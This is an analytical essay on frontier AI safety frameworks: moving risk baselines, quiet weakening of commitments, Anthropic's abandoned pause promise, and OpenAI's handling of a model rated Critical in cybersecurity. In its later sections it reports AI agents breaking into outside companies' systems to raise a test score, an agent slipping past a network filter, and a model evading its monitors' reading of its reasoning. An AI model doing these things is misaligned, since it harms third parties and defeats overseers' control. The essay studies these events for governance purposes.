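NASA's engineers moved their standard of comparison unintentionally, but some frontier safety frameworks build a moving standard into the rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that mature industries usually use fixed criteria to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, while many AI organisations increasingly use marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Developers choose different baselines, and if a baseline moves, total risk can rise undetected.

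Several clauses listed in *Silent Revision* use a comparison of this kind or make one possible:

- Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows marginal risk relative to competitors to inform decisions about deployment. Version 2.0 had no such provision.
- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "high" or "critical" system without comparable ones.
- OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it makes by compressing, further training or copying from a model below the "high" threshold.
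- Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, for example to twice the rates of 2020–2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates".

OpenAI's exemption for derived models rests on the assumption that they differ too little from the original to need new measures. The self-torturer makes the same assumption about neighbouring settings. It may be true of most changes. But if a developer tests changes one at a time, and each is too small for its test to detect, it may never notice a large total change. Suppose a test is accurate to within 5 points and each new model scores 3 points more than the last. No comparison between consecutive models will show a clear difference, but ten steps add 30 points, which a comparison with the first model would reveal.

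The phrase "historical rates" allows the baseline to move. If research speeds up by 30% a year and the developer compares each year only with the one before, it never sees a doubling. After three years, research is 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times as fast as at the start.

Comparisons with rivals' models are better justified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies marginal risk to models that anyone can download. Such a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get easily elsewhere. The framework therefore asks for the most intensive testing of models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. It acknowledges that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Even a good comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later. The best closed models can also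 be a misleading baseline, because the abilities of a closed model that refuses dangerous requests aren't available to the public in the way that a downloadable model's are.

Two rival companies can keep raising the risk even if each compares its models accurately with the other's. Suppose the most dangerous model available has a risk level of 100, and each company will release a model up to 5% riskier than the other's latest. If they take turns releasing models at that limit, the level rises to 105, 110, then 116, and reaches 163 after ten releases. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening because several companies measure their risk relative to competitors.

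A company in this position ignores how its release affects its rival's next decision. If the rival would have released at 105 anyway, the first company's step added nothing, and the marginal comparison was correct. If the rival was waiting for someone else to go first, the step added its own 5% and made the next step acceptable. Neither company can easily find out which is true, and both benefit from believing that the other would have gone ahead anyway.

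### A budget for total risk

A developer could instead limit the total risk it adds from a fixed date onward and count every release toward that limit. If the limit is 5% and each release carries a 2% risk, two releases add almost 4% and a third would bring the total to 5.9%, so the developer must stop, make the third safer or openly raise the limit. In the rivals example, a cap at 20% above the starting level would allow three releases and block the fourth, which would reach 122.

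A risk budget keeps the starting point fixed and makes a developer count even negligible increases in risk. But somebody has to estimate those increases, which is much harder for an AI release than for a shuttle part. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and without that figure a developer has no limit to compare the total with. They argue that an explicit tolerance would also let people see if a company later weakened it. Where probabilities are too uncertain, a developer could at least test each model against the same old model and add up the differences.

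Separate budgets would not limit the risk from the whole industry. If four companies each used up a 5% budget, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Once a company has used up its budget, it also faces the time inconsistency of a single expensive decision to stop. The budget makes clear when the company has promised to stop, but doesn't make it keep that promise.

### Small changes to the promises

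A developer can also move the threshold itself by changing a few words at a time. *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of companies' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, its threshold, how firmly it bound the company or what the company had to do in response to a result. He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

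Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account. xAI published none for the other four. A strict standard required the account to show readers that a commitment had changed and in which direction, and 64% of material changes failed it. A lenient standard required the account only to mention the kind of commitment that had changed, and 30% failed it.

Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. If these count as changes, weakenings make up just under half of the total, so we can't conclude that frameworks mostly shrink.

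Under the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, they failed to disclose 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. So companies were about as likely to mention the general area of a change whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed when they had weakened it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and the people who write these accounts may simply be proudest of what they have added.

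Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that dropped the 2020–2024 rates. The same revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and changed a promise that a safety case "will be updated" to say that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". In its account of its February 2026 revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pause commitment, but under the strict standard it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes.

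A serious limitation of the study is that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, did the first round of coding and Zhu alone checked it. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and sampled 45 of the rest, then re-examined 249 entries on which later runs of the model disagreed. Two other Claude models largely agreed with the final codes on whether a commitment had weakened, but agreed less on whether the company had disclosed it. The percentages also give a change of committee the same weight as a change of threshold.

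An auditor who reads only the current version of a company's framework accepts every undisclosed change as part of the baseline, much as NASA's review panels accepted earlier judgements about erosion. Zhu recommends that companies list each material change and its direction. California's law requires a justification for a revised framework, and the European code requires a changelog, but neither requires such a list.

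### Thresholds from years ago

Some advocates of a pause want to undo the drift by applying the thresholds people would have set years ago. A conditional pause plan written in 2020 might have called for development to stop if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close. These advocates think companies should act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. In their view, whether a model strictly met the condition matters little, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

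One objection is that those thresholds were naive. People in 2020 might have assumed that an AI able to deceive its testers would also be close to escaping their control. If a model deceives people in a staged test but can do little harm, that assumption was wrong, and someone who had known this in 2020 might not have wanted the pause. Hindsight is also a problem, because a person who reconstructs a 2020 plan today knows which abilities have arrived and can choose those as the conditions.

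People who have grown used to a danger will think the old threshold was naive. In 1985 a NASA manager could have said the same of the rule that O-rings must not erode, and pointed to the flights that had landed safely. The developer should have to explain what it has learned that makes the behaviour less dangerous than it seemed, and not just point out that nothing terrible has happened yet.

A company could test each new model against the thresholds in its first published framework as well as its current one, and publish both results. A real framework from the past is a better comparison than an imagined one, because nobody can choose its thresholds with hindsight. Some of the old thresholds would turn out to be mistaken, but the company would have to say so and explain why.

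## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic's promise to pause changed over that period, and people still disagree about whether the company broke the promise.

### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had a list of dangerous capabilities and required protections. Some protections had to be ready before the company trained a model of that level, and others before it released one. The company wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or to delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. The company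 used "scaling" to mean making models more capable in any way, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

Anthropic warned that the protections for higher levels might require research breakthroughs, so the pause was meant to cover cases in which the company did not yet know how to make a model safe enough. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

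Anthropic measured the danger of a model against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company wrote that if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to do so.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports one exception: Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". For example, it might do so if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and if AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

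Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, tied the training pause to one requirement, the ASL-3 security standard against theft. Anthropic could keep training a model that it was not yet ready to release, as long as that security was in place. The company also listed milder measures to try first, such as storing a model on an isolated network, and predicted that it would rarely need stronger ones, such as deleting a model's weights.

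The exception for rivals became much broader. According to GovAI, a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe.

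When it released version 2.0, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It began to track gaps in its testing, but it also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and extended the three-month interval to six months. The delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the company still relaxed a deadline after missing it.

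The scheme faced its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for some of its models. Anthropic reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. In the same month it narrowed the security standard. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the biological danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak of the public version than through theft of the model. That explanation may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company first had to meet it.

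### Version 3.0 and what binds the company now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's protections keep the risk acceptable. It divides protections into those that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do and those that it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes the existing ASL-3 protections. The second includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously planned to require of itself at a higher threshold.

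GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep strong protections and is now a reason to proceed without them.

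Some promises to delay survive in an appendix. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, they cover three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
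- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model that meets neither condition could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon without triggering either promise to delay. For this danger, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share warnings with policymakers. GovAI adds that it is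 unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unilateral commitments.

The July revision also settled that the threshold is not reached if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that the existing trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

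Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure and approval. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the danger from its models. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The trust can also demand an outside review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which makes small revisions easier to notice.

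Anthropic also publishes goals that it does not consider hard commitments, and promises to try not to weaken one simply because it can't achieve it. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently produce results, although this one never required the company to hold back a model.

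Anthropic can still change any of its promises with its board's approval, and it must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Because no advance notice is required, it could remove a promise to delay on the day the promise would apply.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause whenever it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it, which also leaves it free not to pause in those cases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company did pause in November, holding back the general release of new advanced models and postponing the early training of its next one.

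Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a more general promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If the company came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would find out. His promise is a conditional pause plan with no threshold, because he doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

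### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is competition. The old policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, and that pausing alone could increase that risk by letting less careful developers take the lead.

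Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition alone does not explain what changed. Anthropic says it recognised from the beginning that one company would probably find some of the later protections difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. It also hoped that whenever a model reached a threshold, it could put its own safeguards in place and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

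The evidence was too ambiguous to persuade many people, and government action was slow. In the company's view, policymakers came to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy for it to meet, but rejected the idea because it went against the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, maintains that a pause by one company was never a core goal of such policies. The escape clause in his 2024 primer supports him. Anthropic's stated goals for the policy also did not include a lone pause. The company wanted to push itself to build safeguards, encourage other companies to do the same, build agreement about the risks, and prepare for cooperation with governments.

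But Anthropic published that account in the announcement that explained why it was dropping the pause. The push to build safeguards also depended on the pause, because staff have less reason to finish safeguards if they expect a launch to go ahead anyway. Karnofsky may be right that nobody wanted a unilateral pause for its own sake, but the threat of one was part of how the policy was supposed to work.

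### Was a promise broken?

Critics object to Anthropic's change to its policy, not to a model that the policy forbade. By its own account, the company made the change before it reached the higher levels.

Critics say Anthropic had presented the commitment as binding. It had used that word in 2023, and as late as May 2025 it called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. The company had always said it would revise the policy, but in version 1.0 it described those revisions as defining higher levels and making course corrections to the existing ones "as we learn more". One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company would revise the policy as it learned what made one effective. He says they never told him that it would follow the policy only if its competitors adopted similar ones.

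Karnofsky describes what Anthropic gave up as "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, and GovAI notes a debate about how strong the commitment ever was. The 2023 wording gives some support to both sides. Anthropic wrote that its scheme "implies" a commitment to pause, but two pages later it made the commitment explicit, writing "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" its containment measures.

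There is also some evidence that people relied on promises like this one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. He doesn't mention the pause commitment, and we can't tell how many people it attracted. But if a company recruits people partly on the strength of its commitments, dropping one affects the employees who relied on it.

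Anthropic's commitment to pause constrained the company somewhat, even though the company could revise it. Revising the policy required board approval and publication, drew public criticism, and led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's other promises. The most general complaint, that a commitment its maker may revise at will commits it to nothing, therefore goes a little too far. But the commitment was only as strong as these deterrents, and they did not stop Anthropic from revising it.

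The criticism continued into October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt the company, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB-53. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but critics of version 3.0 question whether anyone can know in advance when it will.

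Two authors writing for GovAI took both sides seriously, but at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. Breaking the commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have shown that the company considered the danger serious. A report that justifies releasing a model despite a risk judged too high will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

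They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred this last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow. They also admit they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

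This is a reasonable defence of dropping the promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to replace it with so little. The paper itself suggests modest promises that the company could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. It also says that if competition is the problem, the company should press harder for regulation than it has.

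### What explains the change

How much Anthropic gave up in 2026 depends on which earlier version of its policy is used for comparison. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse for not pausing. In October 2024, a footnoted exception became broad enough to cover ordinary competitors. Compared with that version, Anthropic gave up little in 2026 and mostly moved the footnote into the main text. It did not use the exception in February 2026, and it says the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, "has not yet arisen".

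Competition may still be the real reason. Some evidence for this is that Anthropic retained a promise to delay if it has a clear lead, where its argument about rivals doesn't apply. But it gave up more than the argument requires. Worry about rivals can't explain why a model that helps design new biological weapons triggers no delay even when Anthropic is far ahead. It also can't explain why Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence of its lead, when it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead.

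Anthropic also says that it learned something about the safeguards. In May 2025 it wrote that those it would require were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it warned that some might be impossible for one company to build, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the strictest level of security was not currently possible. However, that report came out in 2024, and Anthropic had already cited it in its policy that October. That level is also stricter than the protection against state theft that Anthropic moved to its recommendations.

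Even if Anthropic hadn't foreseen the difficulty, it was a poor reason to drop the pause. The company had promised in 2023 to pause whenever it couldn't provide the protections in time. Learning that it might not be able to provide them made the pause more likely to be needed. In the earlier numerical example, the promise was worth making even for a developer certain to reach its threshold.

Time inconsistency fits the order of events better. Anthropic had already received much of the benefit it credits to the policy, and the burdens of following it were getting closer. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

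This doesn't show that the company was avoiding an imminent pause. Reaching the old threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. It was already publishing similar reports. It also announced openly that it was dropping the pause commitment, and lost trust as a result. A developer that only wanted people to believe its commitment would have kept quiet until the last moment.

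The one development that bears directly on the pause is that governments did not step in. Whether this justified the change depends on whether the plan is taken to be Karnofsky's or the company's. Karnofsky wanted an escape clause for such a case from the start, so he would probably have made the same change in 2023 had he known. The company's 2023 policy had only a narrow exception and ruled out counting rivals' models, which suggests the company would not have made the change then. People deciding at the time whether to trust Anthropic had only that policy to read.

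## What companies did when thresholds or incidents arrived in 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, none of its models had reached a level that called for a pause. Six months later, OpenAI still had a pause commitment in its framework when one of its models may have reached such a level. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its highest risk level for cybersecurity.

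### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of the three dangers it tracks. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

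At that point OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, but expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response at this level.

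The promise was weaker than it appeared because OpenAI could end the halt by specifying a standard, without showing that its safeguards met that standard. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had described the same situation more fully. In a worked example, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training it until safeguards bring the risk down to High and, if a qualified auditor can be found, an outside audit confirms this. Work that makes the model safer may continue. The document calls a pause the "last resort".

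The 2025 revision made the first half of the definition easier to meet. The 2023 version required a model to be able to exploit flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version required this only for "many" well-protected critical systems. OpenAI could probably have argued in 2026 that Astra did not meet the old wording of that half.

### Astra, August 7 to September 3

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion on August 6 from evaluations run over the previous few days. It therefore did not have six months' notice, but it had a more general warning because it had been treating new models as High in cybersecurity since February.

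It announced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them and continued the rest.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that the company was moving safety research to the new environments first. OpenAI had still not updated its framework, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress.

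On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The evidence that Astra was Critical is fairly strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used browser while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the public version. It also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one.

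Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this as a reason to rate Astra only High, but did not.

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra. The standard version refuses advanced requests, including those for working demonstrations of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work.

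It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were sufficient. In a test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol, and OpenAI has other protections in case the model doesn't refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards, had therefore become less reliable for the model that most needed it.

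The 2023 framework required a model to come down to a "medium" risk level before release. The 2025 version drops that level and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards met this condition.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI kept developing Astra after it found that the model might be Critical. It stopped the workloads that lacked the new controls and let the others run while it was still putting those controls in place.

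OpenAI has two defences. On August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and the new controls were in force by the time it confirmed this on September 1. The halt was also meant to last only until OpenAI had specified a standard, which it could claim to have done by listing the controls.

Both defences depend on OpenAI's power to set the standard for Critical and decide when a model meets it. By the time OpenAI found that the model was Critical, it no longer had to stop anything as a result. If a strong suspicion had been enough, as it would be in a plan with Karnofsky's buffer, OpenAI would have had to halt on August 7. The 2023 version counted forecasts, and the 2025 version asks for extreme caution with models that are forecast to become Critical.

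So OpenAI reinterpreted its promise to halt development as a promise to halt each piece of work that lacked the new controls. This is a reasonable way to reduce some of the danger, because a model in an isolated environment is less likely to attack anyone or be stolen. But training there still makes the model more capable, which a full halt would have prevented.

### The pauses of 2026

Only the pause that followed the Astra finding began with a threshold set in advance. The other pauses that year followed incidents, or a judgement that a model or the company was not ready.

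In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. By July 30, a week before the warning about Astra, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at tasks, often while using software tools.

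OpenAI paused again in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters later reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

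Anthropic's first pause also followed break-ins. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused a second time, for a different reason, when it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment than it had at the time.

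| Pause | Cause | What stopped | Length | Stated cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Incident | Training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by August 18 | "Great cost and delays" to research from the new security standards | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | Incident and Astra's abilities | One run, for future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | As above | New safety and security requirements in place |
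| OpenAI, Astra workloads | Threshold | Work that failed the new controls | From August 7, case by case | Monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power monitored | Each workload meets the controls |
| OpenAI, September pause | Incident | Other training, testing and use of the most capable models with tools | From late September, open-ended | — | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement, after internal tests | Public release planned for October | From late September | The planned release | — |
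| Anthropic, training environments | Incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | — | — |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Judgement | Pretraining of the next flagship model | At least six weeks, into January | A later model, and dozens of engineers moved to safety work | Satisfactory progress on security |

OpenAI's summer pauses had mostly ended by September 1, though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei has warned that he will extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

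### Stopping without a promise

These pauses are evidence against the claim that no AI company will ever stop while its rivals are close. Nine months after deleting its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. OpenAI stopped for incidents that its framework did not list as thresholds. Both companies had several reasons to continue. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq.

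Companies need to precommit only to pauses they will not want when the time comes, and an incident can make them want to pause. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI had good evidence that its training environments were unsafe, and continuing unchanged would have exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its staff's trust. Repairing the environments also protected OpenAI's own systems. A pause therefore probably appealed even to managers who cared mainly about the company.

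Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of restraint, since no incident forced it, but it may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. The company had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait for its next product. Amodei had also argued publicly since September that the industry should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that otherwise people would know the talk was a bid to control regulation. Amodei would have lost credibility if the company had never slowed down, even though he had not promised a particular pause.

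The claim that companies will not pause may still be true of long, expensive pauses that only an old promise requires. The events of 2026 did not fully test this. The closest case was Astra, where a preset threshold did apply, but OpenAI chose an interpretation of its promise that let much of the work continue.

### Short, partial and self-judged

A sceptic could describe the same pauses as repairs. Stopping a factory's machines to fix them doesn't show that the owners would close the factory if it were dangerous. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and smaller training runs resumed before the largest one. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued through its delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some, though by no means all, of the lost time.

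A two-week pause is long enough if the safeguards are ready by then. The weakness is that each company decided for itself when it was ready.

OpenAI's experience that summer is a reason to doubt such decisions. By August 18 it had defined stronger rules for isolating training from the internet, and on August 28 it restarted its largest run after judging that the requirements were met. About three weeks later, an agent in a training run, possibly a different one, got past a network filter. The controls had a gap that the company had missed. OpenAI paused again, at least as broadly on paper as the first time, so it did not treat the incident as normal in the way that NASA came to treat damaged O-rings.

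The July incident also came from a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous, such as large training runs, and monitored only some of the other work in which models used tools. It later tested its production safeguards on the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but had not applied them to the test that went wrong.

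In an interview with Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the companies' changes of pace a good first step. But he wanted pacing that others could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. A rival that learns in late November that Anthropic has stopped pretraining could not have taken this into account in its autumn plans, and cannot know whether Anthropic will stop again.

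One of OpenAI's new rules comes closer to what Adler wants. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This conditional pause plan has a threshold, a deadline and a default of stopping. It is much easier to keep than a promise to halt work on a whole model, because each pause stops only one activity and doesn't require giving up a product launch. But OpenAI's employees run the monitors and judge the alarms, so outsiders can't check how often the teams stop.

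Anthropic has no comparable rule for ending its delay. Its leaders will decide in January whether they are satisfied with their progress on security, and by then each further week of delay will mean losing ground to competitors.

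## Commitments a company can make on its own

A developer that expects to change its mind at the threshold can try to prevent this in advance. In the numerical example, pausing is by then worth −4 and continuing is worth 0, because the developer already has the 7 from being believed. To make itself pause, the developer has to either disregard that comparison or change it by making continuing worth less than −4.

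### Resolve

The simplest method is to decide firmly and stick to the decision. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes a 1983 thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka that casts doubt on whether this is possible. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will arrive hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind after that.

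By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so she will have no reason to make herself ill. She can see this tonight, and Kavka thought that someone who knows she won't drink can't intend to. So she doesn't get the million dollars, though she would gladly have suffered a day's illness for it.

A promise to pause has the same structure as Kavka's toxin puzzle. The payoff of 7 corresponds to the million dollars, and pausing corresponds to drinking the toxin. A developer that knows it will continue can announce a pause, but it can't sincerely intend one.

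Somers thinks people are flexible enough to form the intention. The woman might convince herself that the billionaire is lying and will force her to drink, or she might be someone who believes she never breaks her word. He sees an intention as only a plan, which can change. This may work for one person, but it is harder for a company, where hundreds of people know that nothing will force the company to pause.

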